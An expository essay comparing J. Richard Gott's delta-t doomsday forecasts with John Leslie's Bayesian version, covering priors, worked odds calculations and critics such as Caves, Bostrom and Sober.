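# Leslie's Bayesian objection to Gott's delta-t doomsday argument

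## Gott's method for predicting how long things last

The doomsday argument uses probability to draw conclusions about humanity's future from our position in its history. J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, holds that the present age of the human race is enough to put numerical limits on how much longer it will last, as long as we are not observing it at a special time. John Leslie, a philosopher at the University of Guelph in Canada, holds that our position can only revise an estimate of the risk that we have already formed by looking at actual dangers. Gott's calculation has no way to include such an estimate. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) started with a risk of about 5 per cent that humanity would die out within five centuries, based on nuclear war, new diseases, the loss of the ozone layer and similar dangers, and the doomsday argument raised this to 40 per cent.

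The cosmologist Brandon Carter had the idea before Gott or Leslie. He presented it at a Cambridge meeting in the early 1980s but never published it, for reasons he explains in *Doomsday Revisited* (Carter 2022). His original calculation assumed that population had always grown exponentially, doubling about once a generation. On that assumption, the people who have already lived are only about as numerous as the people alive now, and if we hold a typical place in the whole series, growth has to stop within a few generations. Carter then looked at the United Nations estimates and found that the doubling time had roughly halved with each doubling. This meant that the human past was much longer than he had assumed and included about ten times as many people as are alive today. The alarming conclusion no longer followed, but he could still conclude that the number of people still to come is probably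 of the same order as the number who have already lived.

According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Leslie heard rumours of Carter's idea from the physicist Frank Tipler and in 1989 was the first to set it out clearly in print. Gott reached his own version independently and published it in *Nature* in 1993. Bostrom's chapter *The Doomsday Argument* (2002) is the standard exposition of both versions.

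### Bayes' theorem and the urn

Leslie's version applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence. Gott's critics use the same theorem against him, so it helps to know its terms before reading his argument.

The prior probability of a hypothesis, or prior for short, is the probability you give it before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence. (It is not the probability of the hypothesis, although the word invites that reading.) The posterior probability, or posterior, is the probability of the hypothesis once you have taken the evidence into account. Where there are two rival hypotheses, the theorem is easiest to use in the form of odds:

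posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood under the first hypothesis ÷ likelihood under the second)

Leslie liked to explain this with an urn. Suppose an urn holds either 20 balls or 1,000, which you think equally probable, and that one ball has your name on it and the rest have other people's. Someone draws the balls at random, one at a time, and yours comes out seventh. If there were 20 balls, yours was equally likely to come out in any of 20 places, so the likelihood of seventh place is 1/20. If there were 1,000, it is 1/1,000. The first likelihood is 50 times the second, so your even odds become 50 to 1 in favour of 20 balls, a probability of about 98 per cent.

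The seventh draw does not rule out the large urn, since somebody's ball has to come out seventh from that urn too. How probable each urn is after the draw also depends on how probable it was before. If you had good reason to think the large urn 50 times as probable, say because you had watched someone fill it, the same draw would make the two urns equally probable.

Leslie and Gott agree on this arithmetic. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, adapts Leslie's story, using numbered balls and urns of 10 and 1,000, and gets 100 to 1. The urn story becomes the Carter-Leslie doomsday argument when people replace the balls and birth order replaces the order of drawing. Your birth rank, or your place in the order of all human births, is around 60 billion. You are more likely to have that rank if there will only ever be 200 billion people than if there will be 200 trillion,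 so an early end to the human race becomes more probable than you had thought.

### The derivation of Gott's rule

Gott's argument rests on an assumption borrowed from astronomy. It contains no rival hypotheses and, on its face, no prior. Since Copernicus moved the Earth out of the centre of the universe, astronomers have tended to assume that our location is not special. When Edwin Hubble saw galaxies receding from us equally in every direction, astronomers concluded that the view must be much the same from every galaxy, rather than that ours was at the centre of an explosion. Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*, justifies this assumption on the grounds that there are few special places and many ordinary ones, so you are more likely to be in an ordinary one. He extends it to time with the temporal Copernican principle, the assumption that we do not observe a thing at a special moment in its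 existence.

From there to a forecast takes four steps.

1. Let the thing last for a total time T, and let its age when you observe it be t. The time it has left is then T − t.
2. If your moment of observation is not special, t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and T.
3. There is therefore a 95 per cent chance that t falls in the middle 95 per cent of T, which leaves out the first fortieth and the last fortieth (2.5 per cent each).
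4. At the early edge of that middle stretch, one fortieth of the thing's life has passed and thirty-nine fortieths remain, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the late edge these proportions reverse, and the future is 1/39 as long as the past.

Gott argues that, with 95 per cent probability, a thing will last for a further 1/39 to 39 times its present age. He calls this the delta-t argument.

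There is nothing sacred about 95 per cent, and Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, gives the general form. Choose any number Y. The chance that you are observing during the first 1/(1+Y) of the thing's existence is just 1/(1+Y), and if you are, then what remains is at least Y times what has passed. In symbols:

P(future ≥ Y × past) = 1/(1+Y)

This is Gott's rule. With Y = 1, the probability that the thing will last at least as long again as it already has is one half. The probability falls to a quarter with Y = 3 and to one in forty with Y = 39, which is the upper 2.5 per cent cut off in step 3.

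The argument depends on step 2 and on the move from step 3 to step 4. The even spread of t in step 2 is a claim about how your observation came about. Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, treats it as an empirical claim with testable consequences. Step 3 concerns where an observation will fall within a lifetime T, whatever T may be, while the forecast in step 4 uses a known age to estimate an unknown T. Caves denies that probability theory allows this reversal without a prior for T, an objection that Gott had already answered in 1994 when another critic raised it.

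### The Berlin Wall and the human race

Gott thought of the method on holiday in the summer of 1969, between Harvard and graduate school at Princeton, when he visited the Berlin Wall and wondered how long it would last. The Wall was then eight years old. He had no special knowledge of relations between East and West, but he had not timed his visit to see the Wall go up or come down; he just happened to be in Europe that summer. He therefore gave himself a 50 per cent chance of being there during the middle half of the Wall's existence. At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over and three quarters would remain, so its future would be three times as long as its past. At the end, its future would be a third as long as its past. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50 per cent chance of lasting between two years and eight months (a third of eight years) and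 24 years (three times eight) more. It came down in November 1989, twenty years after his visit.

This one success is weak evidence for the method, because a forecast made at 50 per cent confidence should fail half the time. Gott later collected more systematic tests, on Broadway plays and the world's political leaders.

For the *Nature* paper, Gott switched to the 95 per cent level, which is more common in science, and applied the rule to *Homo sapiens*. Our species is about 200,000 years old. Dividing that age by 39 gives the lower limit and multiplying it by 39 gives the upper, so with 95 per cent probability humanity will last at least another 5,100 years or so but less than 7.8 million.

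Gott takes some encouragement from the total lifespans that this implies, between 205,000 and 8 million years, because other species fall in the same range. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years and the Neanderthals 300,000, while mammal species average 2 million. In the 2007 paper he also uses the mammal record alone to predict how much longer a randomly chosen mammal species will last, and gets between 50,000 and 7.4 million years. The upper limit is nearly the same as in his prediction for humanity's future, but the lower limit is ten times higher. Some agreement was likely anyway, because the upper limit of his prediction for humanity is some 1,500 times the lower.

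Human spaceflight was 32 years old in 1993, so Gott's method predicted that it would last between 10 months and 1,248 years more. That is short compared with the prospects of the species, and Gott urges us to plant a colony on Mars while we still can. By the time of a later television interview, *J. Richard Gott III*, the programme was 37 years old and the upper limit had grown to 1,443 years, because each year that a thing survives adds 39 years to the limit.

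### Counting births instead of years

Step 2 is difficult to apply to people. If you are a random human being, you are more likely to find yourself in some years of human history than in others, because some years have far more people. Most of the people who have lived so far lived late in that history. Bostrom's remedy is to measure time on a "population clock" that moves forward one unit with each birth. Each unit then holds exactly one person, so it makes sense again to treat every unit as equally likely.

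Bostrom applies the same factors of 39 to the 60 billion births he takes to have occurred so far, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion births still to come. Gott's own accounts of 1997 and 2007 forecast the species' future in years, based on its age of 200,000 years.

Converting births into dates requires a guess about future populations. Bostrom supposes that the world's population levels off at 12 billion and that each person lives for 80 years, which gives 150 million births a year. By Gott's rule, there is a 75 per cent chance that fewer than 180 billion births remain, three times the 60 billion so far. At Bostrom's rate, 180 billion births would take 1,200 years. A much smaller population, or much longer lives, could spread the same number of births over millions of years.

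A more recent calculation in *Scientific American* starts from 117 billion births and assumes that 132 million babies will be born each year indefinitely. It puts the last human birth between 295 and 2,659 years from now, with 50 per cent probability. Gott's rule applied to the age of the species, again at 50 per cent, gives between about 67,000 and 600,000 years. The intervals do not overlap, although both calculations apply the same rule to the same species, because one measures the past in births and the other in years. Averaging the results would not resolve the conflict, since a moment picked evenly from the years of a growing population is not picked evenly from its births. Applying the rule therefore requires deciding whether our position is random among years or among births, and the temporal Copernican principle, as a statement about moments, does not settle this.

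Gott does count people when asking whether we shall colonise the galaxy. Colonisation would multiply the population by about a billion. You would then be among the first billionth of all humans, so Gott puts the chance of colonisation at about one in a billion. This is his rule with Y equal to a billion and births as the unit.

### Where Gott would not use the rule

Gott restricts the rule to observations made at a time unrelated to the thing observed. You could not use it at a friend's wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because you are there to see it begin. A guest who tried it an hour after the vows would conclude, with 97.5 per cent confidence, that the marriage had less than 39 hours left. You could use the rule later, on a date that has nothing to do with the marriage. Gott applied it to the Prince and Princess of Wales, who had been married for 11.8 years on the day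 the *Nature* paper appeared. They divorced a little over three years later, well within the predicted limits.

Gott's method also does not apply to the universe as a whole. Intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang, so our observation of the universe was not equally likely to come at every point in its history.

When there are actuarial data, meaning a record of how long similar things have lasted, the assumption of an ordinary moment may still be sound, but the record will usually give a narrower range. Gott compares the two methods to two telescopes. A crude one places an X-ray source somewhere inside a large box on the sky, and a better one places it inside a small box, usually within the large one. The crude telescope was not wrong, but you would still use the better one. When someone in an audience asked about his own prospects, Gott replied that at 46.3 years old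 he could expect between 1.2 and 1,806 more years. Gott himself says that a life table gives a better prediction.

Bostrom complains that Gott never goes much beyond such examples to say in general when the method applies. But the examples do show why Gott thinks it suits the human race. We did not arrive to watch the human race begin, and it has always had humans to observe it, so the problem with applying the method to the universe does not arise. Most importantly, "We know only one human race," as Gott puts it, and nobody has statistics on how long other intelligent species last that we could use instead of his method.

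Gott also answers the objection that this century is special because we have computers, genetic engineering and rockets, any of which might secure our descendants an enormous future. He argues that most people live when the population is high, and that people make discoveries, so an ordinary person should expect to live in a century with many discoveries. If one of today's discoveries did guarantee a billion years of intelligent life, nearly all the observers in our lineage would live after it and be its products, and Gott asks why you are not one of them.

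## Leslie's objection: a risk estimate must be revised, not replaced

Leslie's calculation starts from an estimate of the risk posed by threats such as nuclear weapons, whereas Gott's would give the same result if nobody had ever built one. Leslie does not present this as an attack on Gott, and his article of February 1996 names Gott only as an ally who had rediscovered Carter's argument. But the way Leslie sets out the argument implies an objection to Gott's, which Bostrom later made explicit: we need an estimate of the risk before we can revise it to account for our position in history.

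### From a list of dangers to a revised risk

Leslie's argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The evidence about known dangers gives some probability that humanity will end early. This is the prior.
2. Your birth rank is more probable if humanity ends early than if it lasts and multiplies.
3. By Bayes' theorem, evidence that is more probable under one hypothesis than under its rival raises the probability of the first.
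4. An early end is therefore more probable than the dangers alone would suggest.

The first premise takes up most of the article. Leslie points out that nuclear weapons are spreading even to poor nations, and that a country's vaccine might fail against a new disease it had engineered. Methane escaping from warming land and seabeds could cause more warming, which would release more methane. Other dangers on his list are more speculative. A physics experiment might upset a field that fills all of space, starting a bubble of destruction that would expand at nearly the speed of light. Tiny machines might copy themselves out of control, though probably not for two or three centuries, and computers might replace us. He also includes bad philosophy, because some philosophers teach that extinction would be no tragedy. His book *The end of the world* (1996), published a month later, covers the dangers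 at much greater length.

Leslie calls the resulting figure, a 5 per cent risk within five centuries, a "guesstimate". The engineer Ronald Bracewell complained in *Apocalypse sooner or later*, his 1996 review of the book for Times Higher Education, that after so much detail Leslie never combined the separate risks mathematically, as an actuary would, and just reported what he felt inclined to say. That is a fair criticism of the number, but it weakens the argument less, because the argument needs a prior but would work with a different one.

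For the second premise, Leslie compares an early end for the human race with a long future. Because of the population explosion, about one in ten of all the humans born so far are alive today, so if the human race died out soon, you would have had a fairly ordinary place in its history. If it goes on for many more centuries at its present size, perhaps only one human in 10,000 will have lived when you did, and if it spreads through the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one in ten million. He also imagines a universe in which 100,000 technological civilisations of similar size will evolve. One of them has to be the first, but if everyone in all of them believed their own was first, only about one person in 100,000 would be right.

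Bostrom makes this loose idea of being ordinary into a rule, the self-sampling assumption: you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers who actually exist. If you are a random draw from all humans, the probability of having any particular birth rank is one divided by the total number of humans, as long as the total is at least that large. Your rank is therefore more likely under the smaller total. Sober and other critics deny that we are random draws from anything.

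Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, uses a thought experiment from Leslie's book to argue that your birth rank counts as evidence even though you have always known roughly when you were born. You are in a sealed room and have no idea of your birth rank. You think it equally probable that there will be few humans in total or many. If you learned that your rank was higher than the smaller total, you would know that there will be many. So if you learn instead that your rank is low enough to fit both totals, your confidence in "many" has to fall. Otherwise learning your rank could only raise that confidence, and you should have raised it beforehand. Bostrom thinks it makes no difference that you were never in such a room. It matters only whether you have taken the evidence fully into account, and people who have not met the doomsday argument presumably haven't.

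The third premise turns Leslie's 5 per cent into 40. His article gives the two percentages without the calculation that connects them, but we can work out the likelihood ratio they imply from the odds form of Bayes' theorem. A risk of 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19, and a risk of 40 per cent is odds of 2 to 3. Dividing the second by the first gives

(2/3) ÷ (1/19) ≈ 12.7

Leslie in effect treats our birth rank as about 12.7 times more probable if humanity dies out within five centuries than if it doesn't.

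Someone who has looked at the same dangers and puts the risk at 0.1 per cent starts with odds of 1 to 999. The same ratio turns these into odds of about 1 to 79, or a risk of about 1.3 per cent, which is more than twelve times the original estimate but still small.

### A shift with no date attached

Leslie was already careful about this in 1990, when he wrote, in a paper Sober quotes, that strictly speaking the argument "is only for a shift" in an estimate of the risk. Sober adds that Leslie gives no minimum or maximum for humanity's future, whereas Gott gives both. Mark Greenberg, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books and rejected its argument, describes the conclusion in the same way. As he describes it, the conclusion is only that our best estimate of the probability that we shall die out, whatever it may be, is too low, and it includes neither a date nor a probability.

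Leslie chose the period of five centuries before doing any calculation, so it is not a prediction. In a later article, *'Doom soon' scenarios* (2002), he uses a different period, asking how probable it is that humans will survive for millions of years more. He answers that the dangers alone would suggest about 80 per cent. He then takes our early position into account and concludes that extinction "quite probably" awaits us before we have made much of a start on colonising the galaxy, but he gives no revised percentage. Gott put the chance of colonisation at one in a billion without considering what might prevent it.

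You could derive an interval like Gott's from Bayes' theorem by giving a prior probability to every possible total number of humans and updating them all, but the interval would depend on the prior you chose. Leslie usually compares only an early end to humanity with a late one, which is enough to show which way the probabilities shift.

### The same birth rank with different priors

Leslie's examples often start from lopsided priors. *The Long View* (Reilly 1998) repeats one about a lottery. You think it 98 per cent probable that 1,000 people have entered and 2 per cent probable that only 10 have. Your ticket is then among the first three drawn from the urn, which is 100 times more probable with 10 tickets than with 1,000. The probability that only 10 people entered rises from 2 to 67 per cent. If you had started from even odds, it would have risen to 99 per cent.

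*The Doomsday Argument* does the equivalent sum for the human race. Bostrom supposes, for simplicity, that there will be either 200 billion humans in total or 200 trillion, and that the evidence about war, disease and so on gives the smaller total a prior of 5 per cent. Your birth rank of 60 billion has a likelihood of 1 in 200 billion under the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion under the second, so the ratio is 1,000. The calculation runs:

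posterior odds = (5 ÷ 95) × 1,000 ≈ 53 to 1

The probability of the smaller total rises from 5 per cent to about 98 per cent. Evidence about actual dangers still matters despite this large shift, because the result depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the evidence for a long future were much better, and the smaller total had a prior of only 0.001 per cent. Multiplying those odds by 1,000 gives about 1 to 100, so the posterior is about 1 per cent and a very long future is still 99 per cent probable.

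Gott's rule cannot take this difference into account. The 60 billion humans born so far would be the first 0.03 per cent of a total of 200 trillion, so the rule gives a probability of 0.03 per cent that the total will be at least that large. The table compares this figure with the probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives for several priors.

| Prior for 200 billion | Posterior for 200 billion | Posterior for 200 trillion | Gott's rule for 200 trillion or more |
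|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 98% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 0.03% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 99% | 0.03% |

The last two columns are not strictly comparable, because Bostrom's example allows only two totals and Gott's rule allows any. But the core of the objection is that the last column would stay the same whatever we found out about asteroids or germ warfare. Two people who agree about the likelihoods can reasonably reach estimates of 2 per cent and 99 per cent because they have different evidence about the dangers, yet Gott's rule gives them both 0.03 per cent.

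Leaving out the prior is a familiar mistake in medicine, and Greenberg gives an example. A disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test for it wrongly gives a positive result for 1 per cent of healthy people. Jane, picked at random, tests positive. About 100 healthy people in every 10,000 will test positive along with the one who is ill, so her chance of having the disease is about 1 in 101, though most people, including many doctors, think she probably has it. The test result is strong evidence, but the disease is so rare that she is probably healthy. Greenberg tells the story as a warning about Leslie, whom he finds too casual with Bayes' theorem. It applies with more force to Gott, whose method leaves out the prior entirely.

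### The plot to blow up Stonehenge

Bostrom gives a vivid example of what goes wrong without a prior. On the same trip in 1969 Gott also saw Stonehenge, and he later gave its age at the time as 3,868 years. His rule puts the chance that it would stand for at least one more year at 3,868/3,869, or 99.97 per cent. Bostrom asks you to imagine that you belong to a terrorist group that has everything ready to blow it up tonight. The plot doesn't change Stonehenge's age, so the rule still gives 99.97 per cent, and you would be foolish to believe it.

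Gott could answer that he would not use the method there, because the night of an attack is not an ordinary moment in Stonehenge's history. That seems right, but you know the moment is special only because you know about the explosives. If such evidence can rule out the method for Stonehenge, evidence about nuclear weapons and engineered viruses might rule it out for the human race.

Gott does let statistics on similar things override his rule, but he thinks there are none for the human race. Sober doubts this, since we know how long many other species have lasted. The Stonehenge plot raises a further difficulty because it is information about one monument rather than a statistic. It matters even if you don't know how long any other monument has stood. The dangers in Leslie's survey are the same kind of information about our species.

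Bostrom concludes that Gott could save his method only by restricting it to cases where we have no other relevant information, and that the future of humanity is not such a case. He calls Gott's version of the doomsday argument incorrect and Leslie's "a great improvement", mainly because Leslie insists on using the prior. But he also finds several faults in Leslie's version, and he thinks the doomsday argument ultimately fails even after he has repaired them.

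### Why it is still worth reducing the danger

Leslie concludes that trying to reduce the risk of extinction is worthwhile, though people sometimes hear the doomsday argument as a prophecy that would make trying pointless. Anything that makes extinction less likely lowers its prior probability, and a lower prior gives a lower posterior.

The effect can be large. Suppose that disarmament treaties and better control of dangerous germs halved Leslie's prior, from 5 to 2.5 per cent. With the ratio of 12.7 implied by his figures, the posterior would fall from 40 per cent to about 25. A cut of 2.5 percentage points in the prior thus becomes a cut of about 15 points once we allow for our birth rank. If the prior fell to 1 per cent, the posterior would be about 11.

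Bostrom's suggestions for doing this include nuclear disarmament, an early-warning system for meteors and more care with high-energy physics. Leslie (2010), in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, still holds that our chances of colonising the galaxy cannot be high, but says we should work to make them as high as possible. Gott also wants us to act, by settling Mars, but his rule would give the species the same forecast the day after the settlers arrived as the day before.

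### If the future is not yet settled

Leslie's 40 per cent is lower than his own description of our position seems to require. If one human in ten lives at about our time in the short future and one in 10,000 in the long one, the likelihood ratio is about 1,000, the same as in Bostrom's example. A prior of 5 per cent should then rise to 98 per cent. In the book Leslie is more hopeful, and puts the chance of surviving the next five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves a risk of perhaps 30 per cent.

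Smith (1998) reports in *John Leslie, The End Of The World* that Leslie privately explained to him why the revised figure was no higher than 30 per cent. The prior was again 5 per cent, but Leslie thinks the universe may well be indeterministic to a significant extent, meaning that its present state does not completely fix what will happen. A rise from 5 to 30 per cent implies a likelihood ratio of about 8.

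In the lottery, the urn holds either 10 tickets or 1,000 before anyone draws, so your early draw is evidence about a number that already exists. The total number of humans is similarly fixed in a deterministic world, because the present state of the world determines it, even though nobody knows what it is. In an indeterministic world, the total may depend on events that could still go either way. The urn would then hold no definite number of tickets when you drew, and it is much less clear what you could learn from your early draw. Reilly therefore lists a largely deterministic world among the assumptions on which the argument makes most sense.

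This weakens the shift but doesn't remove it. Present conditions may already have made a long or a short future nearly certain, even if a few events remain open, and to that extent the comparison with the urn still holds. Leslie's percentages look like a compromise, but he gives no formula for how much indeterminism should reduce the shift. Nobody else could therefore derive 30 or 40 per cent from his premises.

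Leslie (1999) makes the same allowance in *Risking human extinction*, where he describes a "weakened form" of the argument for a world that is probably indeterministic. He thinks humans may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. Later, in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (Leslie 2008), he accepts that the argument may be unable to support any strongly pessimistic conclusion in an indeterministic world.

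## Whether Gott's method contains a hidden prior

Gott's method does contain a hidden prior. His 1993 paper never mentions one, but in 1994 he said which prior it was. It is harder to say whether that prior makes sense for the human race, and whether Gott identified it correctly, which Caves denies.

### A fact about samples and a forecast about one thing

The delta-t argument starts from the claim that about 95 per cent of observations made at random moments fall in the middle 95 per cent of the durations concerned. This claim about samples needs no prior, because it holds whatever the durations are. But each of Gott's forecasts is about a single thing of known age.

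Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, illustrates the difference with a fan at a baseball game. If the fan announces that half the people in the stadium are in the first half of their lives, nobody finds it remarkable. If he tells the parents of a one-month-old that their baby has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before tomorrow's game, they are alarmed enough to report him. He could also tell the 60-year-old in the next seat that he has an even chance of reaching 120. Gott's rule gives both forecasts. The announcement about the crowd may well be true, but it supports neither forecast, because the crowd mixes people of all ages, and the rule underestimates how long babies will live and overestimates how long old people will.

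Caves gives another example in his earlier paper. Terrorists lock you in a room and tell you that a timer will run for 30 minutes and then release poison gas. They drug you, and when you wake the timer is running. Before you read it, you can reasonably assign a probability of one half to being in the first 15 minutes. Then you see that 20 minutes have passed. Gott's rule now gives a probability of two thirds that at least ten minutes remain, but you know that exactly ten remain.

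Your prior in that room puts all its weight on a single duration. Usually it is much more spread out, but once you know a thing's age, your forecast still has to depend on how probable you think each longer duration is.

### The letters to *Nature*

P. Buch, one of two critics who made related complaints in *Nature* in 1994, objected that the total duration T is unknown, so one must assign it a prior and then update on the observed age using Bayes' theorem. Buch worked out which prior would produce Gott's rule and thought it unreasonable because its probabilities do not add up to 1.

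S. Goodman accused Gott of relying on the principle of indifference, the much-criticised rule that you should give equal probabilities to possibilities when you have no reason to prefer one. As Sober summarises the complaint, if you know nothing about how many years something will last, you also know nothing about the square of that number, but giving equal probabilities to values of one means giving unequal probabilities to values of the other. For example, if you spread your belief evenly over durations from 0 to 100 years, you give the thing a 50% chance of lasting less than 50 years, but if you spread it evenly over the square of the duration, from 0 to 10,000, you give it a 50% chance of lasting less than about 71.

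Gott replied that some versions of the principle are sound, including his Copernican principle. He also accepted Buch's Bayesian version of his argument and the prior that Buch had found objectionable, the vague prior proportional to 1/T. The statistician Harold Jeffreys had recommended this prior for a positive quantity of unknown size. It gives every doubling the same probability, so a duration between one and two years is as probable as one between 100,000 and 200,000. Goodman's example is not a problem for this prior, because a prior of this form for T gives a prior of the same form for T squared.

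With the vague prior, Gott's rule follows in a few lines. Let t be the present age.

- Likelihood of age t: 1/T if T is at least t, and 0 otherwise
- Prior: proportional to 1/T
- Posterior: proportional to 1/T × 1/T = 1/T², for T of at least t

The area under 1/T² from t upwards is 1/t, so we multiply by t to make the total probability 1. The posterior is therefore t/T², and

P(T ≥ (1+Y)t) = t ÷ (1+Y)t = 1/(1+Y)

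which is Gott's rule. There are infinitely many doublings, so the prior cannot add up to 1, but the posterior does. Gott thinks that is enough, and Caves agrees with him on this point.

Gott illustrates the calculation with a puzzle from Jeffreys. You change trains in a foreign town of unknown size, and the first tram you see is number 100. If the town numbers its trams from 1 upwards, how many does it have? The vague prior gives an even chance of 200 or more and a 10 per cent chance of 1,000 or more. You would get the same answers by assuming you were equally likely to see any of the trams.

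### Does the vague prior suit the human race?

Gott defends the vague prior mainly on the grounds that any intelligent observer could use it and that its results agree with the Copernican principle. The philosophers Monton and Kierland, who mostly side with Gott, point out in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006) that this defense is circular if the prior is meant to support the delta-t argument independently.

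They find a better argument from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Suppose you visit a park of geysers on another planet and know nothing about how long geysers erupt. A clock beside one shows that it has been erupting for 10 minutes, and a clock beside another shows 10 years. If you have no idea of the timescale, your forecast for the second should be your forecast for the first with "years" in place of "minutes". Jaynes proved that only the 1/T prior treats all scales alike in this way.

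Even this kind of ignorance cannot be assumed about everything at once. In *Against the Copernicans* (2007), Brian Weatherson imagines two plays, which we can suppose have run for 20 weeks and 10 weeks. By Gott's rule, the newer play has an even chance of running for another 10 weeks. But both plays have been running together for 10 weeks, so that joint run also has an even chance of lasting another 10. This leaves zero probability that the newer play outlives the older one within those 10 weeks, which is absurd. If the plays were independent, the chance of both surviving would be 2/3 × 1/2, or one third. Weatherson concludes that the rule is deeply mistaken. A defender can reply, as one of his readers did, that the pair should not have the same prior as each play, but then someone has to decide which things get the vague prior.

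Gott says he uses the vague prior for the human race because he doesn't know the scale of the problem, not because he thinks it has none. He adds that people who form a prior by thinking about the dangers may disagree with one another, since they are only speculating. Leslie's figure of 5 per cent is a guesstimate, which gives Gott's point some support.

But the vague prior is not neutral about the dangers. If humanity is 200,000 years old, Gott's rule puts the chance that we die out within the next five centuries at 500/200,500, or about 0.25 per cent. Leslie's estimate is 20 times higher, even before he takes our birth rank into account. Anyone who shares his view of nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would therefore find that Gott's argument makes extinction in that period less likely than they already thought. Monton and Kierland make a similar observation about people who see almost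 no hope of our lasting a million years. Gott's rule gives us one chance in six of lasting a million years more.

I expect an ignorance prior to be replaced once we have relevant information, and Gott partly concedes this. He agrees that if you formed a prior from the properties of the human race, you should multiply it by the likelihood of our present age and end up more pessimistic, as Carter and Leslie argue. But he doesn't think anyone's prior is good enough to be worth using.

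### What you learn by finding a thing in progress

Caves thinks that Gott's Bayesian version is wrong even on its own terms, because it uses only half of the evidence.

Suppose that half of all plays run for 10 weeks and half for 100, and that they open at random times. You choose a theatre and an evening at random and find a play on stage. Long runs fill ten times as many evenings as short ones, so the odds are 10 to 1 that this is a long one. Then you learn that the play is in its fifth week. That week is a tenth of a short run but only a hundredth of a long one, so this favours a short run by 10 to 1. The two factors cancel, leaving even odds, the same as if you had seen the play open and heard five weeks later that it was still going.

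In general, finding a thing in progress multiplies the prior by T, and learning its age multiplies it by 1/T:

prior × T × 1/T = prior, for T of at least t

Gott includes a factor of 1/T for the probability of observing a particular age in something that lasts a total time T, but omits the factor of T for the greater chance of encountering longer-lasting things. If both are included, they cancel, and you learn from the age only that the thing has not ended yet. You rule out every duration shorter than the age and rescale the rest of the prior. On this analysis, Gott's reasoning about the Berlin Wall was right only until he took its age into account, because he then knew he was eight years into its history and could no longer treat his visit as a random point in it.

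Gott's rule follows from this calculation only if the prior is proportional to 1/T² instead of 1/T. A 1/T prior gives no forecast, because its total weight above the present age is infinite. Caves allows that 1/T² is a reasonable choice when you cannot identify any time scale, past or future, for the thing in question. He thinks this is rare, because governments and magazines change hands over a generation or so, and stone erodes at a certain rate.

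Gott's rule can give the wrong probability when you know the time scale. Suppose an atom entered an excited state 15 minutes ago, and that this state lasts 20 minutes on average. Another hour is four times the state's present age, so Gott's rule gives it a 20 per cent chance of lasting that long. Physics gives e^(−60/20), or about 5 per cent, and would give the same figure if the atom had entered the state a second ago, because the chance of decay doesn't depend on how long the atom has been excited. Buch had raised exponential decay in 1994, and Gott agreed that his method does not apply when you know the decay rate. The example is therefore an argument against using the rule everywhere. Gott says he doesn't do that, but his list of applications makes Caves doubt it.

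Bostrom had already made the main point in a 1997 paper, as he notes in *The Doomsday Argument*. He states it as a requirement that you could not have made your observation before the thing began or after it ended. Gott could have gone to Berlin before the Wall went up or after it came down, so finding it there was some evidence that it would last a long time. The case of the human race is less clear, because no human being could exist before it began or after it ended. Whether your existence should count as finding the race "in progress" depends on the self-indication assumption, which matters just as much to Leslie's argument.

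Monton and Kierland reply that Gott's argument does not require his prior to describe all the things that will ever exist. It could describe the things that exist now, in which case it already includes the factor of T. The mathematics allows this, as Caves himself notes, because a prior of 1/T² for things in general becomes 1/T once you know that the thing is in progress. Gott argues similarly that anyone who forms a prior by examining the human race is examining a species that has survived. The dispute is therefore about whether you should be ignorant of the scale before or after you find the thing in progress. Monton and Kierland think that rationality does not settle this, but the forecast depends on a chosen prior either way.

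### Six old dogs

In late 1999 Caves emailed his department to ask about pet dogs, and deposited a notarised list of 24 dogs. Six were more than ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its current age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live that long. If Gott believed his rule, he should have expected to gain $3,000 on average, with an 11 per cent chance of losing money overall.

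Gott refused, saying "I don't do bets." His better reason was that the rule applies to a random dog from the list and not to the oldest ones, which are "special by definition". By the middle of 2008 all six dogs were dead, and Caves would have won $6,000.

Gott expected his 95 per cent intervals to be right for at least 22 of the 24 dogs. There is no contradiction, because the interval for a 12-year-old dog runs from about four more months to 468 more years. If the dog dies at 15, the interval is correct but Gott loses the bet.

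His reason for refusing is harder to reconcile with how he uses the rule. He says the rule should work for your dog because your dog is unlikely to be special. But if your dog is 12, you know it is old because you have a prior for how long dogs live. Caves complains that Gott makes forecasts for individual things of known age but will bet only on a whole sample. With the human race, there is no sample to bet on.

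### Forty-four plays and 313 leaders

Gott's systematic tests have the same limitation. On 27 May 1993, the day his *Nature* paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were open on and off Broadway. By the time of his 2007 paper, 40 had closed, all within the 95 per cent limits. There were also 313 heads of state and government in power on 27 May 1993. By July 2003, his intervals had been right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one undecided, a success rate of 94.55 per cent.

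These are good results, but the intervals are very wide. Sober compares this kind of test to testing a coin for fairness by seeing whether 100 tosses give between 1 and 99 heads. A note to his paper has a stricter test by an anonymous referee on the 38 plays that had closed by the start of 2002. The referee divided each run into twentieths and counted how many plays were in each twentieth on Gott's chosen day. An even spread would put about two in each, and the counts ranged from none to four with no obvious pattern. Twenty of the plays were in the first half of their runs and 18 in the second.

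So Gott's day looks like a random moment in the lives of those plays, which supports the claim about samples. But it would also look random if every play ran for exactly 100 days, as long as they opened at different times. A play on its 90th day would then have ten days left, while Gott's rule would give it an even chance of running at least 90 more.

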